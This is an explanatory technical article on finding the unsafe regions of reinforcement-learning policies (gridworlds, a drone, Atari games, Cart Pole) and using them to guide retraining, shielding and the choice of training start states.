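# Using discovered unsafe regions to guide retraining, data collection and shielding in reinforcement learning

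## What an unsafe region is and what can be done with one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a road, and receives a numerical reward after each action. Training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. A trained agent can do very well overall and still act dangerously in certain situations, which together make up its unsafe region. Engineers can find this region by testing the agent or by verification, which means proving mathematically what it will or will not do. They can then train the agent further in those situations or build a guard that intervenes in them, and estimate how often something will still go wrong.

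### States, policies and safety

Researchers describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which usually has five parts: the set of states, the set of actions, the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, the reward for each such step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). "Markov" means that the current state is assumed to contain everything about the past that matters for the future, so a car's state needs its speed as well as its position.

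A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and is now usually a neural network. As Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, the network maps the agent's observation to a probability for each action, and the agent takes the most probable one. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

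Safety enters this picture only as far as somebody has written it into the rewards. Testers therefore state it separately, as a safety property: a precise statement of what must not happen in an episode, such as "the agent never enters the lava". An episode that violates the property is a failure. Since the environment is partly random, the same policy can start twice from the same state and fail only once, so the useful quantity is a probability. Write $p_\pi(s)$ for the probability that an episode satisfies the property if it starts in state $s$ and the agent follows π throughout. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, set a threshold δ and count the policy as safe from $s$ when $p_\pi(s) \geq \delta$. The unsafe region is everything else:

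$$U(\pi) = \{\, s : p_\pi(s) < \delta \,\}$$

People choose both the threshold and the horizon, which is the length of time over which the property has to hold. Pranger and colleagues use a threshold of 1.0 in a gridworld, meaning no chance of failure, and 0.95 for a simulated drone. An example in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, by Pranger and Könighofer (2026), allows a 5 per cent risk within the next 15 steps. Raising the threshold or lengthening the horizon can only enlarge the region or leave it unchanged, so the size of a region means little unless both are stated.

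### A gridworld with lava

The gridworld is small enough to illustrate all of this. Pranger and colleagues built it in Minigrid, a public library of gridworld environments. It has 7 × 7 cells and the agent can face in four directions, which makes 196 states. The agent has to reach a green goal cell without touching the lava. Slippery tiles surround the lava. When the agent tries to move forward from a slippery tile, it succeeds with a probability of 3/9. It slides to the tile on its left or right with a probability of 1/9 each, and to the tile diagonally ahead on either side with a probability of 2/9 each. So if the only lava nearby is diagonally ahead on the left, trying to step forward has a 2/9 chance, about 22 per cent, of ending in it.

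They trained two policies for 500,000 steps each, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava. Every training episode for π₁ began in the same state, while each episode for π₂ began in a state drawn uniformly from all 196. Using model checking, which computes safety probabilities from a model of the environment, they found that π₁ was safe from 145 states and unsafe from 51, a little over a quarter of the grid. π₂ was safe from every state where safety was possible. One policy of each kind is too few to measure the effect reliably, but π₁ probably did worse because its training episodes seldom reached some states, so it had little chance to learn what to do there.

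### What retraining can fix

Some states in an unsafe region are already harmful, such as those where the agent is standing in lava. Others look harmless but lead to harm whatever the agent does. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) uses the example of a car and a kerb. A car that has mounted the kerb has violated the safety property. A car too close and too fast to avoid the kerb by braking or steering is in an unavoidable-failure state. A car a kilometre away has many ways to avoid the kerb, so if it still drives into it, the policy is at fault. Retraining can correct the policy only in states like this last one, where failure is avoidable.

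Let $p^*(s)$ be the highest value of $p_\pi(s)$ under any policy. If $p^*(s) < \delta$, every policy fails at the chosen threshold. If $p_\pi(s) < \delta \leq p^*(s)$, the policy fails but another would pass, so repair is possible in principle.

A computer can find the unavoidable states by working backwards from the harm. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) gives a procedure for the strict case, in which any possible bad outcome is treated as certain. The procedure starts with the states where harm has occurred and marks every action that might lead into one of them. When every action available in a state is marked, it marks the state too, and it repeats these steps until there is nothing new to mark. Every state still unmarked has at least one safe policy.

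In the gridworld, this procedure stops at once. According to the description above, an agent slips only when it tries to move forward, so next to the lava "forward" is marked but turning on the spot is not, and no state outside the lava has all its actions marked. Pranger and colleagues give no breakdown of the 51 failing states, but every one that is not itself a lava cell should be repairable, which agrees with the result for π₂. An agent can satisfy the safety property by turning in circles forever and never reaching the goal, so anyone who retrains for safety has to monitor the return as well.

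Schmalz and Jain use "fault" only for the bad decision itself, meaning a state from which the agent could have stayed safe, together with an action that may lead to a state from which it cannot. If a policy walks in a straight line into the lava from four cells away, all four states are in the unsafe region, but only the last step is a fault.

Papers use different terms for states from which failure is unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls them "irrecoverable", and *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) contrasts "irrecoverable" states with "viable" ones. Pranger and Könighofer call a state "dangerous" when no action in it meets the threshold. Schmalz and Jain call such states "unsafe" and the set of them the "unsafe region", so their unsafe region excludes the states that retraining could fix.

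Because of this difference, a raw count of failures is a bad guide to how much retraining could achieve. The drone, for example, has to reach a goal among buildings in a gusty wind, in a model with 25,517 states. Pranger and colleagues tested policies for five levels of wind noise. At the second-highest level the policy failed from 15 states where safe behaviour was possible, and at the highest level from 775. Random testing of the same two policies produced on average 613 and 1,120 failed tests. A random test would seldom begin in one of those 15 states, so nearly all of the 613 failures must have begun either where safe behaviour was impossible or where the policy met its 95 per cent standard and was unlucky.

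Nobody can compute $p^*(s)$ on a real road, and *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation* (2020) assumes that no driving agent can avoid every possible accident. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) offers a practical substitute for $p^*(s)$ by testing whether a cautious policy escapes from the same situation. If it does, the failure was avoidable, and the escape suggests how to improve the planner. If the cautious policy also crashes, the failure may still have been avoidable, because a better policy might have escaped. The cautious policy also has to do more than simply stop, since stopping can cause a rear-end crash.

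### The forms a region can take

In the gridworld, the region is a list of 51 states. Such a list is impossible when positions and speeds are continuous, so researchers use coarser descriptions, each of which fails in a different way.

An unsafe region can be described as a cluster, which is a group of similar states. In Pranger and colleagues' model, the Atari game Skiing has roughly 2.2 million states. They grouped the states where decisions matter most into clusters, tested a fifth of each cluster, and marked the whole cluster as unsafe if a single test failed. This method can label safe states as unsafe when a test fails, and it can miss unsafe states in clusters where every test passes. Clusters can also be used to build rules that a person can read. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses decision trees to produce rules that list which groups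 of states an episode must pass through, and which it must not, for the agent to fail.

A box in input space gives a range for each network input, for instance "distance below two metres and speed above five". Mazouni and colleagues describe ProVe, a tool that keeps splitting the ranges until it can determine, for each box, whether the network's choice breaks a stated rule. It then reports the violation rate, which is the share of the input space where the rule is broken. With a violation rate of 2 per cent, the share of episodes that fail could be higher or lower, since the agent may visit those boxes constantly or never. ProVe conveniently needs no knowledge of the environment's dynamics, but this means it checks single decisions without following their consequences.

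Simulator users often describe an unsafe region by the conditions at the start of failing episodes, such as speeds, positions and weather. They can rerun each point in the region as a test or start retraining from it. They usually begin with one counterexample, either a starting state that leads to failure or a whole failing trajectory, and can only guess how far the region extends around it until they test nearby points.

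Finally, a safety critic can define the region. This is a learned function that predicts how safe a state or action is under a given policy, and the region is every state whose predicted safety falls below a chosen threshold. This works for camera images and continuous motion and needs no hand-built model. But the boundary is only as accurate as the predictions, and if the training data contains few failures, the critic has little to learn from in and around the unsafe region.

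### Why a high average reward proves little

Suppose that one episode in a thousand enters the region and fails. With the gridworld's rewards, and ignoring the discount, the average return is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−1) = 0.998. A perfect policy would get 1, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. A test of 100 episodes would also have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no failures. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) observe that it is difficult to cover even a small fraction of the state space by random sampling, especially over long time horizons. If the test episodes all start where the training episodes did, as they might for π₁, they may never reach some parts of the region.

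A less obvious problem is that the policy that maximizes reward may itself be unsafe. Training in the gridworld used γ = 0.95. Suppose one route to the goal is safe and another is five steps shorter but has a 1/9 chance of ending in the lava. For simplicity, assume the fall happens when the agent would otherwise have reached the goal. If reaching the goal at that moment is worth 1 and falling is worth −1, the risky route is worth 8/9 − 1/9, or about 0.778, slightly more than the safe route's 0.95⁵, or about 0.774. More training on the same rewards would only reinforce the agent's preference for the risky route, so removing that part of the unsafe region requires changing the rewards or constraining the actions.

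### The loop, and why the map goes out of date

The work is a loop. Testers look for failures and map the states from which they arise, setting aside those where no policy could have done better. Engineers then retrain the policy on the remaining states, or they leave it unchanged and add either a shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions, or a recovery policy, which takes control near danger. The states set aside still matter, because the agent can learn to avoid entering them even though it cannot learn to escape them. The testers then run both new and old cases and estimate the residual risk, which is the remaining probability of failure in use. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, list finding failures and estimating their probability as separate tasks. A search that is good at provoking failures does not by itself show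 how often they would happen.

The second round of tests cannot rely on the first map, because $U(\pi)$ depends on π. For a property with no time limit, and a state where no harm has yet occurred,

$$p_\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\; p_\pi(s')$$

where $P$ is the transition probability. The safety of one state thus rests on the safety of the states that follow it. If retraining changes the agent's choice in one place, the probabilities can change in every state that leads there, including states where the agent still does what it did before. A neural network adds to the difficulty, since the same weights serve all states, and an update that corrects a step at the edge of the lava may alter a choice on the far side of the grid. A safety critic trained on the old policy goes stale for the same reason.

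The unavoidable-failure states are the exception because they don't depend on the policy. As *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) explains, they are determined entirely by the environment's dynamics and the choice of what counts as harm. Testers can reuse that part of the map from one round to the next as long as the environment stays the same, but a stronger wind or a more slippery floor would change it.

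## Finding and mapping where a policy fails

After each round of retraining, the old map of the unsafe region is out of date, so testers need a mapping method that is practical to repeat. Running the policy from every state is feasible only for small problems, and running it from random states wastes most of the effort on situations where the agent's choice of action hardly matters. Better methods choose where to test, and they differ in how they choose and in how much the tester must know about the environment beforehand.

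### Testing where decisions matter

In importance-driven testing, Pranger and colleagues choose which of a policy's decisions to check by how much the choice of action matters. For example, one wrong step beside lava may end the episode, while an agent in the middle of an empty floor can turn left or right without consequence. The method requires a complete model of the environment, including all transition probabilities, and a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. It alternates between calculating on the model and querying the policy in a few chosen states.

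The calculation gives two numbers for every state $s$. The optimistic estimate, $e_{opt}(s)$, is the highest probability of satisfying the safety property that any policy could achieve if it agreed with all the answers collected so far. The pessimistic estimate, $e_{pes}(s)$, is the lowest such probability. The tested policy must lie somewhere between them:

$$e_{pes}(s) \;\leq\; p_\pi(s) \;\leq\; e_{opt}(s)$$

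A state is safe if $e_{pes}(s) \geq \delta$, because even the worst choices in all the unchecked states would meet the threshold. A state is failing if $e_{opt}(s) < \delta$, because even the best choices would miss the threshold. Every other state stays undetermined. Before the first query, no answers constrain the choices, so $e_{opt}(s)$ equals $p^*(s)$, and the states that fail at this point are exactly the unavoidable-failure states.

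To choose the next queries, the algorithm works out how much is at stake in each state:

$$e_{opt}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e_{opt}(s'), \qquad rank(s) = \max_{a,a'} \big( e_{opt}(s,a) - e_{opt}(s,a') \big)$$

The rank is the gap between the best and the worst available action, assuming perfect behaviour afterwards. The algorithm queries the policy in the highest-ranked states, deletes from the model every action the policy did not choose there, and recalculates. Each deletion leaves fewer possible behaviours, so the optimistic estimates can only fall and the pessimistic ones can only rise. The algorithm stops when the gap between these estimates is small everywhere (below 0.05 in the experiments) or when the testing budget runs out. It always terminates, because a model with one action left in each state has only one possible behaviour.

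The slippery tile described earlier has lava diagonally ahead on the agent's left and nowhere else within reach, so a step forward has a 2/9 chance of ending in lava. From any other landing place the agent could stay safe by turning forever, so $e_{opt}$ is 7/9 for stepping forward. It is 1 for turning, which gives the tile a rank of 2/9. Out in the open, every action leaves a safe continuation, so the rank is 0. The algorithm therefore queries the policy on the slippery tile. If the policy steps forward, the algorithm removes the other actions from the model, $e_{opt}$ drops to 7/9, and the state fails at a threshold of 1. This changes the rank of the ordinary tile just behind, with the agent facing the same way. Its rank was 0, but stepping forward now leads to a state whose $e_{opt}$ is only 7/9, so its rank rises to 2/9 and the algorithm adds it to the queue. The failing area spreads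 backwards from the lava in this way until it reaches states where the policy turns away.

For π₁, the policy that always started training in the same state, the process classified all 196 states in five rounds, querying only 33 of them. The pessimistic estimate assumes the agent takes the worst action in every unqueried state. Even then, the agent cannot reach the lava from the 145 safe states, because every route passes through a state where the policy is known to turn away. When Pranger and colleagues kept the model checking but picked states at random, they had to query almost the whole grid, and the run took about 26 seconds, compared with 12 for the ranked version.

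Pranger and colleagues report the total of 51 failing states but not the first-round count, which would show exactly how many were unavoidable. Only the lava cells are beyond repair, and each counts as four states, one for each direction the agent can face, so the number of unavoidable failing states is a multiple of four. Since 51 is not, at least three of the failing states are due to the policy. The true number is probably a good deal higher, because the failing area kept growing as the queries came in.

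The drone model, with 25,517 states, is a harder test. The policies for the three weakest winds were safe wherever safety was possible, while those for the two strongest failed in 15 and 775 states where failure was avoidable. The ranked method took 269 seconds at the lowest wind level, compared with 1,793 for random queries, and 2,422 seconds at the highest, compared with 4,016.

Pranger and colleagues also adapted the method to evaluate return. In a 426-state model of part of Barcelona, it found several crossings where a policy took a turn that left too little time to reach its destination.

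The skiing game has about 2.2 million states, and testing every important one is slow, so Pranger and colleagues used the clusters described earlier. They formed these from states whose rank exceeded 0.8, with an average of 25 states per cluster. Testing a fifth of each cluster cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but the total time fell only from 127 minutes to 86. The skier avoided collisions unless it started too close to an obstacle.

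Testing only a sample of states from each cluster reduces the number of tests but loses the guarantee. If one state in a cluster of 25 is unsafe, five random tests miss it 80 per cent of the time, and if five are unsafe, the tests miss all of them 29 per cent of the time. Errors also spread, because the algorithm uses each cluster's result as if it were certain when it recalculates the neighbouring states. Wrongly marking a cluster safe makes the routes into it look safe, while wrongly marking it unsafe enlarges the unsafe region around it. Pranger and colleagues found that larger clusters enlarged unsafe regions more and needed more follow-up tests.

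Even without clustering, the proof holds only for the model. If the real floor is more slippery than the modelled one, a state certified as safe may be unsafe.

### Backing away from failures

Often a simulator is available but a table of transition probabilities is not. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler and colleagues (2022) explore the simulator with a depth-first search, which keeps taking actions from its current state until it reaches the goal or an unsafe state. From an unsafe state, it backtracks to the most recent state with untried actions. The path that reaches the goal becomes a reference trace, and the abandoned branches show where that path passed close to unsafe states.

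Tappler and colleagues call a state "bad" if every policy is certain to reach an unsafe state from there. A boundary state is not bad itself but has an action that may lead to a bad state. The search approximates boundary states with the states on the reference trace where it entered a branch and had to backtrack. This definition of "bad" is much narrower than unavoidable failure at a threshold δ. It excludes a state from which even the best policy crashes nine times in ten, so retraining may still be unable to prevent some failures near a boundary.

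Chance complicates the search, because an action that looked harmless once may be deadly the next time. The algorithm therefore repeats each action. If $p$ is the smallest transition probability in the environment and $c$ the desired confidence, the number of repetitions is

$$\frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.1$ and 90 per cent confidence, the formula gives 22 attempts. In the gridworld, where the rarest slip has a probability of 1/9, it gives 20. But it covers only one outcome at a time. Stepping forward on a slippery tile has five possible outcomes, and 20 attempts reveal all five only about 80 per cent of the time, so a search over thousands of states will miss some outcomes.

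Once the boundary states are known, the tester replays the reference trace up to one of them, then lets the trained policy take over for a fixed number of steps. A wider set of tests switches to the policy slightly earlier or later. Another set goes back a few steps and tries every combination of actions before the policy takes over. The tests exclude the bad states themselves, because an agent that has already lost cannot show whether it has learned to be safe.

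Tappler and colleagues tried this on agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros. Their search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents had taken days on a cluster. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10 per cent of the simplest tests, and one with the largest set of actions failed about 38 per cent. The tests were set in places chosen for their danger, so these rates are weak evidence of how often Mario dies in an ordinary game. For retraining, where an agent fails along the level may matter more. The agent with the most actions had the least trouble at the early boundary states, which it had explored most during training. Handing control to the agent slightly before or after a boundary also exposed failures that the simplest tests missed.

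Mazouni and colleagues object that the method has to solve the task before it can test anything, and that it is hard to use in highly random environments. Both points seem right. Replaying a sequence of actions leads to the same state only if the environment responds the same way each time, and a single reference trace doesn't reveal dangers on other routes to the goal.

### Mutating the start

Fuzzing requires less of the tester. In ordinary software testing, it means generating many variants of some initial inputs to see which ones crash the program. For a trained policy, the input is usually the starting condition of an episode, such as the position and speed of a cart or the placement of enemies in a game. The fuzzer changes a starting condition slightly and runs the policy without updating it. It saves any failure and returns promising variants to the pool of starting conditions for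 further changes.

Fuzzers differ mostly in which test cases they treat as promising. According to *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025), MDPFuzz favours starting states where a small change greatly affects the reward, and those whose trajectories are unlike earlier ones. CureFuzz, from *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), uses a measure of curiosity and counts only catastrophic failures, not poor scores. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compares such tools.

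Reward can be a poor guide to finding failures when the policy is already good. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, every successful episode earns the same reward, however close the agent came to failing. They tested a Cart Pole agent that failed 226 times in 100,000 random tests. Random testing took 492 tests on average to find a first failure, while MDPFuzz took 2,341 and CureFuzz 2,183, not counting the 2,000 preparatory runs that each of these two methods needed.

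Lin and colleagues' own method, Prior Random Testing, ignores reward. The tester specifies in advance which starting states should be hardest, such as a cart near the edge with a leaning pole, and the method tries those first while spreading its tests evenly over the whole range. It needed 63 tests to find a failure. MDPFuzz did better in Mountain Car, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Low rewards surrounded the failures there and helped MDPFuzz find one after 96 tests. Lin and colleagues had guessed the hardest starting position slightly wrong, and their method needed 444.

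They also plotted where the failures lay. Most formed solid blocks, in similar places for agents trained with different algorithms, but others were isolated points that only an even spread of tests would find. In Cart Pole, a search that found one block and kept mutating the failures inside it missed another block entirely. The number of failures found therefore does not show how much of the unsafe region the tests have covered, because many failures can come from a small part of it.

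Other searches recombine whole episodes. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) presents STARLA, which splices two episodes where their states are similar and favours resulting episodes that a trained predictor rates as likely to fail. Such predictors can also help estimate remaining risk. A spliced episode may be impossible in practice, so, as Mazouni and colleagues note, its validity is unknown until the agent runs it.

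### Searching beyond the logs

Recorded trajectories can guide the search too. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, combine logs, model checking and a search for counterexamples, which engineers call falsification. They first group the logged states into clusters with short descriptions such as "near the start". Arrows between the clusters carry the frequencies with which the policy moved from one to another. A safety critic then estimates the risk of each cluster as the expected discounted sum of future safety costs, $c$:

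$$Q_{risk}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma_{risk}^{\,t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Clusters above a threshold count as unsafe. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, calculates whether the probability of the agent reaching its goal without entering an unsafe cluster meets the requirement. If not, Storm returns a path through the clusters as a counterexample.

Le and colleagues take such a path as proof that the policy is unsafe, which seems too strong. Two states in one cluster may have different futures, so the graph can join the beginning of one trajectory to the end of another and produce a path that the agent could never follow. A tester should replay the path in the simulator to check it.

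If Storm finds nothing, the logs may simply have missed the danger. A second stage then starts from the riskiest logged states and runs the policy. Five small networks measure how familiar each state is, since they tend to agree on states that resemble the logs and to disagree elsewhere. When a state is too familiar, the algorithm nudges it in the direction that most increases the error in the agent's own prediction of future reward:

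$$s' = s + \alpha \, \nabla_s \big| Q_{target}(s_{next}) - Q(s,a) \big|^2$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the nudge, $Q$ is the agent's estimate of its future reward, and $Q_{target}$ is the same estimate made one step later, with more information. A large gap between them suggests that the agent did not learn enough about this part of the state space during training. The search repeats the nudge up to a fixed depth, then records a violation if the critic's predicted risk is too high.

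The experiments used two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and a simulation of insulin dosing. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each. With a budget of 100 episodes, the guided search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2. In the dosing task, a fuzzer called DRLFuzz found 100 violations, more than the guided search, but they were close to the logged data, while the guided search's were much further away.

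A "violation" in these totals is a state that the critic rates as dangerous, so an inaccurate critic could produce many violations without any collision. Le and colleagues treat distance from the logs as a sign of novelty, but a nudged state may also be far from every logged state because the agent can never reach it, and the algorithm does not rule this out.

They also offer a probabilistic guarantee: the chance that an unsafe trajectory exists and the method misses it is at most δ (here a failure probability, not the safety threshold used earlier). It rests on three assumptions:

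1. Every unsafe trajectory either appears in the cluster graph or begins in a cluster already marked as high-risk.
2. The critic's error stays below a fixed bound for every state and action.
3. The networks recognize unfamiliar states, with a failure probability of at most δ.

The guarantee is best read as a list of conditions to check. Assumption 1 comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the measurements do not support it. The graph preserved the policy's action in 83 per cent of clusters in Navigation2, 51 per cent in Maze and only 37 per cent in the dosing task. A simpler clustering method did worse, and with it Storm found no violations in Maze or the dosing task. The proof also requires the search to visit every unfamiliar region, which a limit of 100 episodes cannot ensure.

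Finally, Le and colleagues add a fallback switch. When the critic's risk estimate for the policy's action exceeds a threshold, a second policy, trained to act unlike an adversary that deliberately seeks danger, chooses the action instead. The switch reduced the violations found by the guided search by about a third, from 94 to 63 in Maze and from 86 to 57 in Navigation2. However, the same critic operates the switch and counts the violations, so the counts omit any danger it fails to detect. With the switch on, the model checker Storm found no violations in a graph built from logs, although the search still found dozens. A clean result from Storm on such a graph is therefore weak evidence of safety.

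### Was success possible?

With a full model, the tester can calculate whether some other behaviour would have avoided a failure. Without one, the tester usually looks for a witness, another agent that succeeds from the same start. Lin and colleagues call a test valid only if some sequence of actions passes it. They checked that the hardest starts in their range were solvable. For the three tasks whose starting ranges they had altered, they also published agents that solve the failed cases.

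Betten and colleagues tested whether other policies could avoid such failures in four simplified Atari games. They used MDPFuzz to collect failures of one strong policy, then had a panel of 15 strong policies attempt the same starts. At least one panel policy succeeded in about 89 per cent of cases in Seaquest, 74 per cent in Asterix and 63 per cent in Breakout, but only 38 per cent in Space Invaders. They suspect that many of the remaining cases are unsolvable, so a raw failure count in Space Invaders could consist largely of failures that no retraining would remove.

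The unsolved cases may have been avoidable, since the panel's policies all came from one training algorithm and may share its weaknesses. In Space Invaders, about 88 per cent of a separate group of policies failed even on cases that the panel had solved, so a larger or more varied panel would probably have solved some of the remaining ones.

A witness can also succeed by chance. Betten and colleagues fix all the randomness in each test, so one success shows that some sequence of actions works for those particular random outcomes. To show that a state meets the definition used here, $p^*(s) \geq \delta$, a tester has to repeat the run with fresh randomness. If $\delta$ is 95 per cent, 59 successes in a row would be enough for the usual 95 per cent confidence.

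Testers can sometimes use a policy's own behavior to identify its faults. Mazouni and colleagues describe a check in which the tester makes a problem easier and sees whether the policy still solves it. If the policy solves the hard version but fails the easier one, the policy is at fault. *Gimitest* (2026) applies this check to Cart Pole by starting the pole closer to upright, and finds over 100 such faults. The check depends on the tester judging correctly which version is easier. A cart rolling to the right may be easier to stop if the pole already leans left, in which case straightening the pole makes the task harder.

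*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* sorts the failures from 15,000 simulated tests by what it takes to avoid them. Changes specific to the planner avoided about half. Some of the others could be avoided only by a change that did not depend on the planner, and the rest were classed as unavoidable.

A failed test may also have nothing to do with safety. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots and other physical AI systems in detailed simulations, separates safety violations from task failures and from runs where the agent never met the hazard. For example, if a test makes a handover more difficult but the robot stops before reaching it, the lack of a violation doesn't show that the robot can do the handover safely. *EAST* also records violations when the agent goes on to complete the task. For AI agents whose work a program can check,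 *ProbeAgent* (2026) attaches a reference solution to every test and validates the test before the agent attempts it.

### What each map can certify

| Method | What the tester needs | What the map contains | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-driven testing | A full model and a deterministic policy to query | A verdict for every state | Safety or failure from each settled state, if the model is right |
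| The same with clustering | The same, plus runs from chosen states | Verdicts that are mostly inferred | Only the failures seen in tests |
| Search for boundary states | A simulator and a task that the search can solve | Dangerous points along one successful route | Failures seen near those points |
| Fuzzing | A simulator with adjustable starts, and often rewards and states | A list of failing starts | That the policy failed from those starts |
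| Verification-guided falsification | Logs and a safety critic, then a simulator | A graph of clusters and a list of states with high predicted risk | Nothing unconditional until someone replays the cases |

A tester who has the network's weights but no model of the environment can also use a neural-network verifier such as ProVe, which checks single decisions.

The right method depends on how the engineers will use the map. For retraining, a list of starting states confirmed to lead to failure may be enough, since training episodes can begin there even if nobody knows how far the unsafe region extends. Shielding requires the region's boundary, because the boundary determines where the shield intervenes, and a boundary drawn from scattered failures is guesswork between the points. If there is a faithful model small enough for a model checker, importance-driven testing is clearly the best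 of these methods, because it is the only one where finding no failures proves anything.

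## Collecting training data where the policy fails

The simplest way to use a list of start states from which the policy fails is to begin more training episodes there. Ordinary training does little to correct these failures because, as the agent gets better at avoiding dangerous states, it gets fewer chances to learn what to do in them. Sampling start states uniformly solved this problem in the gridworld, but a large environment has too many states to cover evenly, so engineers have to choose where to start the extra episodes.

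### What extra starts do to training

Suppose an agent enters an unsafe region in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary episodes, or about 100 times in 100,000 training episodes. If engineers start 10 per cent of those episodes inside the region, the agent visits it about 10,090 times, with 10,000 visits from those episodes and about 90 from the rest. This is roughly 100 times as many visits in the same number of episodes.

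This also changes what training optimizes. Let $\mu$ be the ordinary start-state distribution, $\nu$ a distribution over states in the unsafe region, and $\lambda$ the share of episodes that start from $\nu$. If $J_\mu(\pi)$ and $J_\nu(\pi)$ are the policy's average returns from the two kinds of start, training now maximizes

$$J_{new}(\pi) = (1-\lambda)\,J_\mu(\pi) + \lambda\,J_\nu(\pi)$$

Suppose an update to the network raises the return by 0.5 in episodes that enter the region and lowers it by 0.01 in all others. With ordinary starts, the average return changes by 0.001 × 0.5 − 0.999 × 0.01, or about −0.009, so training tends to move the network away from the update. With 10 per cent of starts in the region, the average return changes by 0.1009 × 0.5 − 0.8991 × 0.01, or about +0.041, so training tends to move the network towards it. Most people would accept this trade-off if the region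 contains car crashes, but 999 of every 1,000 ordinary episodes get slightly worse.

In principle, this trade-off is avoidable. Every Markov decision process of the kind described here has a policy that is optimal from all states at once, and a table with a separate entry for each state could improve the policy in the region without changing it elsewhere. The trade-off arises because a neural network uses the same weights for every state and because training stops before the network has finished learning.

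How deep in the unsafe region the episodes begin also matters. If a car starts a few seconds before the kerb, the policy can learn to brake. If the car starts too close to brake in time, the policy can learn only to avoid getting that close. A few episodes are enough for that, so collecting thousands of them is wasteful.

*Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) describes a method that needs no separate testing phase. Whenever the agent incurs a safety cost during training, the algorithm adds that part of the state space to a collection of "retrain areas", merging areas where it can. New episodes then start either from anywhere in the state space or from one of these areas.

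### When to correct for the extra starts

Importance weighting is a standard correction for oversampling. It multiplies each episode's contribution by the ratio of its ordinary probability to its probability under the new scheme. Suppose ordinary episodes start in the region with probability 0.001, and the new scheme raises this to 0.1009. Each episode that starts there then gets a weight of 0.001/0.1009, or about 0.0099, so the 10,090 episodes have the same total weight as the 100 did before. The only remaining gain is a much less noisy average, because it is taken over 10,090 episodes instead of 100.

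Engineers therefore need the weights to estimate how often the policy will fail in ordinary use or to get the highest ordinary return. They should leave the weights out if they want a policy that is safe from every state where safety is possible, because the weights cancel the extra emphasis.

Some algorithms store past experiences in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Replaying some experiences more often than others distorts the agent's predictions if the choice depends on what happened after the action, but not if it depends only on the state and the action. Suppose an action leads to a crash one time in ten, and the algorithm replays each crash ten times as often as each safe outcome. Without a correction, the network will learn a crash probability of 10/19, or 53 per cent.

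### Evaluation stages

Researchers at Saarland University kept the map of weak spots current by updating it during training. Meerkamp (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Refinement*, alternated between analysing an agent and training it further, with extra episodes starting from its weak spots. This idea led to a method called evaluation stages, which appeared in 2021. Gros and colleagues (2023), in *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, extended it to more algorithms and a second environment. Deep statistical model checking (DSMC) runs the policy from a given state many times and calculates how far the observed success rate may be from the true one, so it needs a simulator but no table of transition probabilities.

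In the Racetrack experiments, where a car has to cross a map without hitting a wall, the method works as follows:

1. Divide the possible starting states into regions and choose one representative state for each. Here every map cell is a region, represented by a car standing still.
2. Train the agent normally for 10,000 episodes.
3. Pause training and run the policy from every representative until the estimate of its performance, $E$, is within the chosen error margin, with 95 per cent confidence.
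4. Shift training towards the regions where $E$ is low.
5. Train for another 10,000 episodes and return to step 3. Ten evaluation stages make 110,000 training episodes in all.

One way to carry out step 4 is to change where episodes start. If region $J_i$ has an ordinary start probability of $\beta(J_i)$, its new probability is

$$p(J_i) = \frac{(1 - E(J_i) + \epsilon_p)\,\beta(J_i)}{\sum_j (1 - E(J_j) + \epsilon_p)\,\beta(J_j)}$$

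where $E$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon_p$ is a minimum priority, set to 0.2. For two equally common regions with success rates of 90 and 30 per cent, the factors are 0.3 and 0.9, so the weaker region gets three times as many starts. The minimum keeps some training in regions that the agent has already mastered. The 2021 version changed the starts without such a minimum, and *DSMC Evaluation Stages* reports that adding it made training more stable and prevented the agent from forgetting parts of the task.

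The minimum also limits how strongly the formula can favour one region over another. The factor ranges only from 0.2 to 1.2, so one region's share can grow at most sixfold relative to another's. If a region makes up 0.1 per cent of ordinary starts and the policy always fails there but succeeds everywhere else, the formula raises its share to about 0.6 per cent. That is 600 starts in 100,000, far fewer than the 10,000 in the example above. The method therefore suits weak spots that cover a fair part of the map better than very rare ones.

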